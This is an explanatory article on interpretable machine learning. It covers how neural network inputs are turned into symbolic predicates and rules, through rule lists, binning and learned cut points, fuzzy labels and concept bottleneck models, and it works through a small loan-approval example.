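# Turning Neural Network Inputs into Symbolic Rules for Transparent Decisions

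## Networks, symbols and rules

A classifier takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed list of classes: spam or not spam, benign or malignant, approve or refuse. Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which compute with numbers that have no stated meaning. Symbolic methods try to make these networks' decisions readable by placing statements that a person can check, such as "debt is high" or "striped chest", between the input and the answer. If-then rules over those statements then make the decision, or at least describe it.

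### What a network computes

A network receives each case as a list of features. For a loan applicant, these might be the years with the present employer, the share of income that goes to debt, and the number of late payments in the past year. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe the simplest kind of network as a stack of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The last layer gives each class a score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

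Training, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It starts with arbitrary weights and feeds the network past cases with known outcomes. It then measures how far the network's answers are from those outcomes and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, if all goes well, the network makes few errors.

A small lending decision shows why such weights do not amount to reasons. A lender asks three yes-or-no questions about each applicant. Does the applicant have a steady job, meaning two years or more with the same employer? Is debt low, meaning that at most 0.40 of income goes to repayments? Are there no late payments in the past twelve months? The lender approves anyone with at least two yeses. Write J, D and P for the answers on job, debt and payments, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The following network, with hidden units A and B, carries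 out exactly this policy:

```
A     = max(0, J + 2D + 2P - 1)
B     = max(0, D - J)
score = A - 0.5B - 1.5        (approve if the score is above 0)
```

An applicant with a steady job and low debt but a late payment gets A = 2, B = 0 and a score of 0.5. One with low debt and nothing else gets A = 1, B = 1 and a score of -1. The network decides both cases correctly, along with the other six combinations. But the policy is hard to find in the weights. In unit A, low debt has twice the weight of a steady job, although the lender counts them equally. Low debt also raises unit B, which lowers the score, although low debt never makes the lender refuse a loan. A network with no hidden units, whose score is J + D + P - 1.5, makes the same eight decisions with quite different weights. A single weight therefore can't be read as a reason for a decision, or even as a definite part of one, without knowing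 all the other weights.

This network has nine nonzero weights and biases, while large networks have billions. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that the mathematics of a trained network is fully known, but researchers lack an account of why those operations produce the behaviour. One obstacle is that a hidden unit need not stand for any one thing. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that networks pack more features into a layer than the layer has units, so a single unit may respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. This obstacle can be overstated, though, and some hidden units can be read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the units in one type of language-model layer can describe a computation as sparsely as the features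 that researchers obtain by training a second network to untangle the first. But even a unit with a clear meaning is only one term in a long sum, as A and B are.

### One policy in four forms

A predicate is a statement about an input that is true or false. "Debt ratio is above 0.40" is a predicate, and "low debt" is its negation. A soft predicate has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A rule is an if-then statement. Its "if" part joins predicates with AND, OR or NOT, and its "then" part gives a class or counts as evidence for one. Most models need several rules, and models differ in how they combine them.

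In a rule set the order of the rules does not matter:

```
IF steady job AND low debt          THEN approve
IF steady job AND no late payments  THEN approve
IF low debt AND no late payments    THEN approve
DEFAULT                             refuse
```

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define this form of rule set as an "OR of ANDs", in which one satisfied rule is enough for a positive decision. Other rule sets contain rules for several classes. These rules can conflict, so the set needs a vote or a default to resolve conflicts.

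A rule list has an order, and the first rule that applies decides:

```
IF steady job AND low debt               THEN approve
ELSE IF NOT steady job AND NOT low debt  THEN refuse
ELSE IF no late payments                 THEN approve
ELSE                                     refuse
```

Taken alone, the third line is false for this lender, who refuses an applicant with a clean record, no steady job and high debt. It applies only to people who match none of the lines above it. Anyone who quotes a rule from the middle of a list also has to say that none of the earlier conditions are met, which can add many conditions when the list is long.

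A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer selects the next question until a path ends in a leaf, which gives the class:

```
steady job?
  yes: low debt?
         yes: approve
         no:  no late payments?   yes: approve   no: refuse
  no:  low debt?
         yes: no late payments?   yes: approve   no: refuse
         no:  refuse
```

Lists, sets and trees are closely related. As Rudin and colleagues note, every rule list is a one-sided tree, every tree becomes a list if one writes out each path as a rule, and the leaves of a tree also form a rule set. These conversions preserve the decision but not the reason a reader would give for it. An applicant with three yeses satisfies all three rules of the rule set above. In the tree, the same applicant reaches a single leaf through the questions about job and debt, and the payment record is not used. If the designer had put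 the payment question at the top, the path would include different facts about the same person, even though the policy was the same.

Weighted rules, finally, add points to the classes, and the largest total decides:

```
refuse starts with 3 points
IF steady job        THEN approve gets +2
IF low debt          THEN approve gets +2
IF no late payments  THEN approve gets +2
```

Two yeses score 4 points, which passes the threshold of 3, while one yes scores only 2. Lenders and hospitals have long used such models, called scoring systems, which *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) defines as sparse linear combinations of variables with integer coefficients. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give the APACHE III score for mortality in intensive care as an example. According to *Models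 That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), the most common models in financial risk scoring today add up a step-shaped function of each feature, and these too convert into rule sets. The resulting rule set can be long. "At least two of three" takes three AND-rules, but "at least five of ten" takes 252, compared with ten weighted rules of one point each.

The general formula for weighted rules covers soft predicates as well. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, write the score of class c for an input x as

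s_c(x) = b_c + Σ_r w_rc · T_r(x)

where b_c is the starting value of the class, w_rc the points (positive or negative) that rule r gives it, and T_r(x) the degree to which the "if" part of rule r is true. Their worked case is a woman of 27 with a master's degree, whose income the model has to place above or below $50,000. A positive score means below. It starts at -1.13. The rule on living outside a family adds 1.79. "Age is young" is true of her to degree 0.92 and carries 1.13 points, so it adds 1.04. "Education is postgraduate" takes away 0.73, and "sex is Female" adds 0.33. With the remaining rules the total comes to 2.85, and the model places her below $50,000. Every step is open to inspection, including the one about sex, which a lender would surely want to know about. But the model applies 28 further rules to her, each true to degree 0.10 at most, and no single rule settles the outcome.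 The reason is the sum.

### Where the symbols enter

Symbols can enter as early as the raw input. This suits tables, where, as Rudin and colleagues put it, each feature is meaningful by itself. For example, a debt ratio of 0.35 can be compared with a threshold and turned into "low debt". It does not suit images, sound or text, since a single pixel of a scanned bank statement does not correspond to any fact about a person's finances. For such data, the symbols have to come from a middle layer. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network detects named concepts ("salary paid monthly", or "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird), and a later part predicts the class from them. The third option leaves the network unchanged and uses symbols only after training, to describe what the network does.

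Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, sort the field by when symbolic knowledge is used rather than where. This adds another option, which is to use that knowledge during training, as a penalty added to the usual error. The lender might, for example, penalise the network for refusing any applicant with three yeses. The penalty pushes the weights towards the rule but doesn't guarantee that the network will follow it, and the finished model may be just as hard to read as one trained without it.

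A network that takes symbols as input does not necessarily use rules to make its decision. The small network with units A and B receives only predicates, but it combines them through weights that a reader cannot interpret from their values alone.

### Rules that decide and rules that describe

In some systems, the rules make the decisions, so changing a rule changes the decisions. In others, a neural network makes the decisions and the rules describe how it does so, though the description may be wrong. *NeuroRule* (2026) takes the second approach. It explains a black-box network with rule sets evolved through recombination and mutation. Each set ends in a default rule for inputs that no other rule covers.

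The usual measure of a descriptive account is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. An account can have high fidelity on typical cases and still be wrong about the network's reasons. Suppose the rule "IF low debt THEN approve, ELSE refuse" is used to describe the lender's network. If all eight combinations of answers are equally common, its fidelity is 75 percent. The rule fails for applicants with low debt but neither a steady job nor a clean record, whom the network refuses, and for applicants with high debt, a steady job and a clean record, whom it approves. If most applicants instead have either three yeses or three noes, the rule's fidelity rises towards 100 percent, although the rule is no closer to the lender's policy.

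This mistake occurred in a public dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary program whose risk scores influence bail, parole and sentencing in the United States. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, found that race mattered in the approximation, and wrongly inferred that it mattered in the same way in COMPAS itself. They add that the real dependence of COMPAS on race remains unclear, as one would expect when nobody outside the company can inspect the formula. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend using interpretable models wherever possible instead of black boxes with separate explanations.

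When the translation is exact, rules that describe the network's decisions can also make the same decisions themselves. One could run all eight combinations through the lender's network, record the answers and condense them into the rule set above without losing anything. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and thirty predicates have more than a billion. Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-Sparse*, avoid this problem by limiting every node of their network to a few inputs. Each node then has a small truth table, which a standard procedure turns into a short AND/OR formula, so the whole trained network converts into rules exactly.

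### A short history

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical program MYCIN, kept their knowledge as hand-written rules and could show which ones had led to a diagnosis. Writing the rules was slow and expensive. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, proposed training a network on examples and using it as the knowledge base instead. Gallant demonstrated this on an imaginary lemonade factory with eight unreliable readings and nine possible diagnoses. The trained network scored about 810 points out of 1,000, compared with 513 for always giving the most frequent answer. It would diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges were normal, provided the other readings fitted. The system, called MACIE, justified its conclusions with if-then rules even though its knowledge base contained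 none, which Gallant found "amusing". El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method for extracting rules from a trained network to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Alexander and Mozer worked unit by unit, turning continuous weights into discrete symbolic descriptions, while other methods ignored the weights and used only the network's outputs. By 1995 there was enough of this work for a review, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). Fewer studies followed, possibly because interest in neural networks had declined.

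Deep learning revived the subject and changed its emphasis. Of the 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that Stan and colleagues reviewed, 79 extract symbols after training, 71 inject them during training, and 123 build them into the computation. Since 2020, extraction has levelled off while the other approaches have grown. Much recent work trains networks that are sets of rules from the start. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) uses nodes that compute AND and OR, and in one case merged five trained models with 34 rules into a single model with 11, although four rules would have classified the whole dataset perfectly. In November 2026, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez examined which components of several such learners matter. Most of the accuracy came from the weights attached to the rules. Rules drawn at random, with only their weights learned, were more accurate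 than every published rule learner of this kind that they tested.

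## Turning numbers and categories into predicates

The lender's policy treats "low debt" as either true or false of an applicant, but the application form supplies a number. Suppose two applicants both have a steady job and one late payment, but one has a debt ratio of 0.39 and the other 0.41. If the cutoff is 0.40, only the first applicant has low debt, so the lender approves the first and refuses the second. A person may have set the cutoff in advance, or it may come from a search through past outcomes or from the same training that finds the rules.

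### Bins fixed in advance

The simplest method splits a feature's range into bins without using the outcomes. Equal-width bins would divide debt ratios at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Equal-frequency bins each contain the same number of applicants, so their widths can vary. Each bin becomes a predicate, such as "debt ratio is between 0.2 and 0.4", and exactly one predicate is true of any applicant.

Rule learners usually split every feature into the same number of equal-frequency bins, which *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) calls a source of avoidable error. Five bins may be too few for income, where they merge ranges with quite different default rates. But five are too many for the number of late payments, which is zero for most people, because the extra bins hold so few cases that their default rates are mostly noise.

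Equal-width cuts are easy to read because they can be round numbers, whereas equal-frequency cuts depend on who applied. "Debt is in the top fifth" describes a position among one lender's applicants, so it corresponds to a different debt ratio at another lender.

### Cuts chosen from the outcomes

Searching past cases for cut points can work better than using a fixed grid. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues, 2026) splits each clinical measurement at the single point where outcomes on the two sides differ most clearly, as judged by a chi-square test. The test compares the counts on each side with those expected if the measurement were unrelated to the outcome.

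Suppose the lender has 200 past borrowers, of whom 50 defaulted. A cut at 0.40 puts 80 borrowers above it, with 32 defaults, and 120 at or below it, with 18. If debt made no difference, the defaults would split 20 to 30. For each of the four counts (defaults and repayments, above and below), one squares the gap from the expected count and divides by the expected count:

144/20 + 144/60 + 144/30 + 144/90 = 16.0

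If a cut at 0.30 puts 120 borrowers above it, with 37 defaults, the chi-square statistic is 5.4. The search therefore keeps 0.40 and repeats the comparison for every other candidate cut. Garcia and colleagues also tried several other criteria and found chi-square the most consistent on their three medical datasets. With one cut per measurement, a clinician can reproduce the model's prediction for a patient with a printed table and a calculator.

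Even the best cut can leave a lot of overlap. In the breast cancer data, the mean radius of the cell nuclei runs from 6.98 to 17.9 in benign cases and from 10.9 to 28.1 in malignant ones, so no single cut on that feature can separate the two.

Medical statisticians have objected for decades to choosing cut-offs by searching the data. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, criticised a cancer study for deriving its cut-offs from the data, and recommended that researchers define groups without examining the data, for example as three groups of equal size. Testing more candidate cut-offs raises the chance of a false positive. A marker unrelated to survival has a 5 percent chance of passing the usual significance test at one pre-chosen cut-off, but a much larger chance of passing at the best of twenty. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* therefore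 accepts a split at the median as unbiased but warns against choosing the cut-off with the smallest p-value.

The objection is strongest when the cut serves as evidence that a measurement matters. It is weaker when the aim is prediction and someone checks the predictions on new cases. Garcia and colleagues chose their cuts from the training cases alone and measured accuracy on other cases, so a cut that fit the training cases only by luck would have led to poor accuracy. But this tests the whole model's accuracy, not whether 0.40 is a better cut than 0.38.

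### Cuts learned with the rules

A search that chooses cuts one feature at a time ignores the rules that will use them. The best cut for debt may be different for people with a steady job than for everybody else. This is a reason to train cuts and rules together, by the same gradual method that sets a network's weights.

A hard cut gives this method nothing to work with. If the cut moves from 0.40 to 0.401 and no applicant lies in between, no answer changes, so the error does not change either. The usual remedy replaces the jump with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. The truth of "debt ratio is above c" for a ratio x becomes

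truth = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − c)/t))

where t, the temperature, sets how gradual the change is. With the cut at 0.40, the two applicants get these truths:

| Temperature | Ratio 0.39 | Ratio 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

The predicate hardly distinguishes them at a temperature of 0.05, and at 0.001 it is practically a hard cut. Training needs the gradual version. For an applicant with a ratio of 0.45, moving the cut from 0.40 to 0.41 lowers the truth from 0.73 to 0.69 when the temperature is 0.05, and the resulting change in error shows which way to move the cut. At 0.001, the truth is indistinguishable from 1 before and after the move. The standard procedure is to start with a high temperature, so that many cases influence the cut, and to lower the temperature as the cut settles.

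Xu, Walter and Vreeken (2025), in *Neural Rule Lists*, built this procedure into NeuRules, a network that turns into a rule list by the end of training. Its predicates have a lower cut a and an upper cut b:

truth = 1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t))

For a band from 0.20 to 0.40 and a temperature of 0.05, a ratio of 0.30 has a truth value of only 0.79, even though it is in the middle of the band, and a ratio of 0.41 has a truth value of 0.45. As the temperature approaches zero, the truth value tends to 1 inside the band and 0 outside. NeuRules keeps the temperature at 0.2 for the first half of training and then lowers it steadily to 0.05. The predicates are still somewhat soft at that point, so the final step keeps the learned cuts but treats them as strict inequalities. A case close to a cut may therefore get a different answer from the finished list than it did during training.

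Each rule in NeuRules has its own thresholds. In a list for heart disease, one rule requires an ST depression (an electrocardiogram reading) between 0.88 and 5.24, and another requires one below 2.65. Separate thresholds help the rules fit the data, but they make the list harder to discuss because no single value marks a "high" reading in every rule.

To test how much learned cuts help, Xu and colleagues reran their experiments with bins fixed beforehand and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses. With equal-width bins, F1 fell by an average of 0.04 according to their text and 0.05 according to their results table. On Ring, a dataset whose features are all continuous, it fell from 0.92 to 0.75. With bins found by clustering the values, the average drop was 0.03 according to the text and 0.14 according to the table. Binning probably does not explain the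 larger figure, which includes a drop from 0.93 to 0.33 on a dataset with no continuous features. The equal-width comparison is more useful, and it suggests that learned cuts help modestly on average but much more when all the features are continuous.

Other systems set their cuts differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification*, present the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL). Its first layer draws 5, 10 or 50 lower bounds, and as many upper bounds, at random within each feature's range. Training selects which bounds the rules use but never moves them. Joining "above 0.21" and "below 0.43" with AND gives a band. With ten random lower bounds between 0 and 1, neighbours are about 0.09 apart on average, so a rule may have to use 0.43 when 0.40 would be best. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic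 Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) describes a network with 10 or 14 cuts per input that move during training. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) describes one that moves the centres of bins instead and afterwards assigns each value to the nearest centre, so centres at 0.30 and 0.50 put a cut at 0.40.

Networks usually train on standardised features, computed by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A loan officer can't interpret a cut at 0.75 in those units without converting it back. If the mean debt ratio is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.12, the cut corresponds to a debt ratio of 0.31 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.40. *DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026), a system that detects attacks on computer networks, avoids the conversion by giving the neural part standardised values and the rules the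 original ones, so a condition on packet length keeps its unit. Training also sets the steepness of each sigmoid, so a reader needs two numbers to understand a predicate, the cut and how sharply it applies.

### Low, medium and high

All the methods so far aim for a crisp predicate or at least permit one, whereas fuzzy labels keep degrees of truth in the finished model. For example, "high debt" might be false up to a ratio of 0.35 and fully true from 0.45, with its degree of truth rising linearly in between. The applicant at 0.39 then has high debt to degree 0.4, and the applicant at 0.41 to degree 0.6. These degrees measure how well the term "high debt" fits each applicant. They are not probabilities, since the lender knows both ratios exactly.

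FLARE, the rule learner of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, covers every measured feature with such labels. Each label has a plateau where it is fully true, and neighbouring labels share a ramp on which one falls as the other rises. The truths of all labels therefore add up to one at every value. With three labels for debt and ramps from 0.15 to 0.25 and from 0.35 to 0.45, the truths are:

| Debt ratio | Low | Medium | High |
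|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.41 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Because the truth values sum to one, "at most medium" is the sum of "low" and "medium", which is again a label with a single ramp.

A feature with L labels has L plateaus and L − 1 ramps. FLARE first places the boundaries so that each of these 2L − 1 segments holds the same share of the training cases. With the usual seven labels, there are thirteen segments and about 46 percent of the cases start on a ramp. Training then adjusts the lengths of the segments, which stay above zero and always fill the feature's whole range. Only cases on a ramp can influence the boundaries, because a small shift changes no truth value on a plateau. A hard cut cannot be trained for the same reason. The benefit of moving the boundaries is unclear because Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez added this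 step along with two other changes, and the three together raised the score by 0.49 points out of 100.

The ramp does not remove the sharp cutoff in the lender's decision. In the weighted rules, refusal starts with 3 points, and a steady job and low debt can each add as many as 2 points for approval. If "low debt" now means "not high", the applicant at 0.39 gets 2 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 points and the applicant at 0.41 gets 2.8, so only the first gets the loan. A yes-or-no decision needs a cutoff somewhere, and soft labels only move it from the predicate to the total. They do change how near misses combine. If the applicant at 0.41 made the late payment only a few days late, a soft version of "no late payments" might be true to degree 0.2. This adds 0.4 points and brings the total to 3.2, enough for approval, whereas hard predicates would have counted both the debt and the late payment as failures.

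It is unclear whether people find such labels easier to read. A word like "high" looks simpler than "above 0.4137", and in FLARE all rules share one set of labels per feature, so the word keeps its meaning from rule to rule. But Wang and colleagues argue that soft rules are much harder to understand than crisp ones, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge that they did not measure human understanding. Their own example gives some reason for caution. In the model that placed the 27-year-old woman below $50,000, "capital gain is high" adds 3.42 points towards an income at or below that amount, while "capital gain is very high" takes 3.94 points away. A reader would be unlikely to guess from the words alone that the two have opposite effects, and has to go back to the numbers to see where each label begins.

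### Features with many categories

Some features, such as housing status ("owner", "tenant" or "other"), have no order, so a threshold cannot divide their values. The standard solution is to give each category its own yes-or-no predicate. A predicate can also name a set, such as "status is tenant or other", so that one rule covers both categories when they should be treated the same way.

This stops working for features with many categories, such as employer or postcode. One of the datasets Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used to test FLARE has a feature with 15,416 categories, most of them too rare to support a rule. A common shortcut is to replace each category with a number, the adjusted share of its past cases that had the outcome. A predicate might then be "employer's past default rate is above 0.12", which can predict well, but the reader learns only that the employer's staff have defaulted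 before.

For features with more than 32 categories, FLARE learns groups instead. It assigns each category a point in a ten-dimensional space, and each label is a region of that space with a centre and a width. A category's truth for a label falls with its distance from the centre, to 0.61 at one width and 0.14 at two. Reducing the training error moves categories closer together when treating them alike improves the rules' predictions. A second small network is trained to recover each category from its point, which discourages points from merging unnecessarily. A further penalty places rare categories farther from the centre of the space.

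To read a rule, one lists the categories in the region, for example "employer is in {A, F, G}". A list of three is clear, though it doesn't show that F may belong only to degree 0.6. But if seven labels split 15,416 categories equally, each list would have about 2,200 entries. Even a short list has no name to explain it, because employers A, F and G were grouped to help the predictions, and someone who knows the employers would have to work out what they have in common.

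### What a cut discards

A hard predicate treats all values on the same side of its cut alike. With the cut at 0.40, debt ratios of 0.05 and 0.39 both count as low, and 0.41 and 0.95 both count as high. The predicate therefore distinguishes 0.39 from 0.41 but ignores the much larger difference between 0.41 and 0.95. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* compares the information lost in a two-way split to discarding a third of the data, and describes the resulting jump in predicted risk at the cut as unrealistic.

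A simple case gives almost the same figure. If a measurement follows a bell curve and the outcome depends on it linearly, a split at the median keeps 2/π, or 0.64, of the variation that the full measurement explains. Three equal groups keep 0.79 and five keep 0.90, provided each group gets its own points. Most of the loss comes from using only one cut, so a model with several cuts per feature may lose little.

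If both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, a single cut groups one of the dangerous extremes with healthy people. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* points out that splitting a variable into two groups makes it impossible to detect such a relation. Rule networks can recover it by combining several cuts. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* gives the example of a rule for objects weighing either less than 0.1 or between 10 and 15, which takes three cuts, one AND and one OR.

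Turning a number into a predicate loses the least information when the outcome changes abruptly at the cut. If a regulation forbids loans above a ratio of 0.40, the predicate "above 0.40" contains everything the regulation takes into account. The loss also matters less when the data contain little information. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* (2026), a study of a coronary care unit, argues that with few recorded outcomes a flexible curve may be unstable, and that cuts fixed beforehand on clinical grounds can be a reasonable compromise. This argument does not extend to cuts found by a search, which are also unstable when outcomes are few.

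### Accurate cuts without a reason

Suppose a trained rule list contains the condition "age is at most 37.5". The software probably put the cut there because the training data included people aged 37 and 38, outcomes differed on either side, and 37.5 is the midpoint. Any value from 37 up to just below 38 would have sorted the training cases identically. A cut at 36 or 39 might have done almost as well, and a new sample might well have produced one of those. The condition can still be accurate on new applicants. But nothing relevant about a borrower changes at 37.5, so if a 38-year-old applicant asks why the cut is there, the lender can only say that it worked on past cases.

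Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang (2026), in *BoolXLLM*, call such cuts arbitrary and ask a language model to suggest better ones. For data on a bank's telephone campaign, standard binning had produced the condition that a call lasted more than 393 seconds. The language model proposed 400, and the rules predicted just as well. The new figure is easier to remember, but it is no better justified than 393. The exact cut mattered little in this one dataset, but rounding could reduce accuracy more where many cases lie close to the cut.

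Cheng and colleagues also have the language model explain the finished rules. One rule favours calls made in March, and the model's explanation is that customers may have had tax refunds to spend. The training used no information about tax refunds, so this explanation is a guess about why the pattern exists, though it may be correct. A reader could easily mistake it for the system's reason for choosing the condition.

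A cut has a reason when something besides its fit to past cases supports it. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* notes that categories can reflect the stages of a disease or a change in treatment, and that established cuts allow comparison with earlier studies. A cut can still have a reason when its exact value comes from data. Saad and colleagues describe a rule for detecting a flood of connection requests that never complete. The rule's logic comes from how the attack works, while the number of requests that should raise an alarm depends on what is normal for the network. A lender could defend a cut on the debt ratio the same way, by first deciding how much income a household needs after repayments and then using data to find the ratio at which borrowers fall short of it.

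## Turning images, text and hidden units into named concepts

Stripes on a bird's chest depend on how thousands of pixels differ from their neighbours, and they move whenever the bird does, so no threshold on a single pixel can detect them. Single words can be similarly ambiguous, since "charge" may appear in a complaint about bank fees or in a police report. A network therefore has to detect such concepts before any rule can use them as symbols.

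### From input to concepts to class

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the prediction for an input x as f(g(x)). The function g turns the image or text into one score per concept, and f turns those scores into a class. The model is a bottleneck because f receives only the scores. In one of the paper's two tasks, g estimates ten features of a knee X-ray that radiologists also grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f computes the severity of arthritis from them. In the other, g scores 112 attributes of a photographed bird, such as wing colour, and f picks one of 200 species.

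Suppose f computes the score of one bird species like this, and accepts the species if the result is above 0:

```
score = 3 × striped chest + 2 × brown wing - 4 × hooked beak - 2
```

For one photograph, g returns 0.9 for the striped chest, 0.8 for the brown wing and 0.7 for the hooked beak. The score is 2.7 + 1.6 - 2.8 - 2 = -0.5, so the model rejects the species. A birdwatcher notices that the "hook" is a twig behind the beak, sets that concept to 0 and reruns f. The score rises to 2.3, and the model accepts the species. An ordinary network doesn't allow this correction. Neither does a model that adds a direct path from the image to the class, because the twig could still influence the answer along that path.

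A correction of this kind changes a number inside the model and is not evidence of cause and effect in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the model's estimate, even if reducing the patient's swelling would not improve the arthritis.

### Three orders of training

Training requires examples with both concept labels and a class. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from the input, while f separately learns to predict the class from the true labels. The two meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, g comes first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

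class error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concept labels count. With λ near zero the model is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential version.

The training order affects whether f can adjust for g's mistakes. If g often misclassifies twigs as hooked beaks, an independently trained f isn't exposed to those errors during training and keeps the weight of -4. A sequentially trained f receives the unreliable scores during training and can give them less weight. Joint training can also change g, so the "hooked beak" score may come to reflect anything that helps identify the species.

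Designers also choose what form the scores take. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) lists three options. Soft scores pass to f as values between 0 and 1. Hard scores are rounded at 0.5, so 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. The third option treats a score of 0.7 as a 70 percent chance of a yes, draws many sets of yes-or-no answers, and averages the resulting predictions. Rounding reduces accuracy but helps limit leakage, in which the scores carry information about the class beyond the concepts they represent.

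### How corrections work in practice

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. On the knee X-rays, where the severity grade runs from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the other two without corrections but the best with all ten concepts corrected, because its f, which predicts the grade from the concepts, had learned from true values.

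One jointly trained model got slightly worse when the simulated expert corrected it. Because its λ was only 0.01, its concept scores did not match the labels closely, and f had learned to rely on those scores, so the true value of a concept was the wrong input for f. A model's accuracy on the class therefore does not guarantee that an expert can usefully correct it.

Correcting the bird model takes an extra step because its sequential and joint versions pass f the raw scores, before the S-shaped curve squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. A raw score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a raw score of 4 becomes 0.98, but no finite raw score becomes 1, a certain yes. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced a missed concept's raw score with the 95th percentile of its scores in training, and a false detection's with the 5th. They also corrected related concepts together, since calling a wing red also rules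 out black and blue. The experts in these experiments were simulated and never made mistakes, unlike real birdwatchers and radiologists.

### Where concept names come from

In the original concept bottleneck models, people supplied both the concept names and the labels. This suits tasks that experts already define through such concepts, as when radiologists use bone spurs to grade arthritis. For birds, the labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as black-winged, every crow received that label. This removes random errors, but it also trains g to predict black wings for a crow whose wings are hidden in the photograph.

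Koh and colleagues tried reading the concepts out of an ordinary network trained only on the classes. They used linear probes, which predict a concept from a weighted sum of hidden units. The probes got 9 percent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3 percent for the concept bottleneck. Training the probes still required the human labels.

Many later systems get their concepts from language models. A language model lists features that might distinguish the classes, and a vision-language model such as CLIP, trained on images with captions, scores how well each phrase fits a picture. Nobody has to label anything, but the language model writes its list without access to the data. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that the lists for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report".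 A photograph cannot show warmth, so the score for "warm to the touch" must depend on something else.

Their own method, the mechanistic concept bottleneck of March 2026, finds the features first and names them afterwards. It starts from a network already trained on the classes and takes the activity a of a hidden layer. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, turns a into a list of features h and then tries to rebuild a from them. If â is the rebuilt activity, training minimises

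‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_j |h_j|

The first term penalises lost information. The second pushes most features to zero for any one image, in the hope that each remaining feature responds to one recognisable thing, which single hidden units often don't do.

For each feature, De Santis and colleagues show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate it and ten that do not. Five of the ten that do not are chosen because they resemble the activating images, so the name has to capture a fine difference. GPT-4.1 proposes a name, which cannot be a class name. It then labels the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and a new concept layer learns from these labels. De Santis and colleagues point out that the new layer is necessary because the name is only a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. The finished model therefore learns its "black wing" score from GPT-4.1's labels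 for black wings, even if the original feature responded to something else.

Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or about $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 concepts in ImageNet, a collection of over a million everyday photographs. The concepts were also easier to detect than those a language model had proposed in advance. Given one bird photograph with a concept and one without, the model scored the first higher 90 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the other system. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because the other system used an object detector to mark the images, which may be less reliable than GPT-4.1.

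The skin-lesion model's concept names are useful but imperfect. The model misclassified one lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero produced the right diagnosis. But some of its concepts for ordinary moles had names about skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 over-interpreted the highlighting that marked the relevant part of each image. They also acknowledge that only the model's last step is readable, while the step from image to concept remains a black box.

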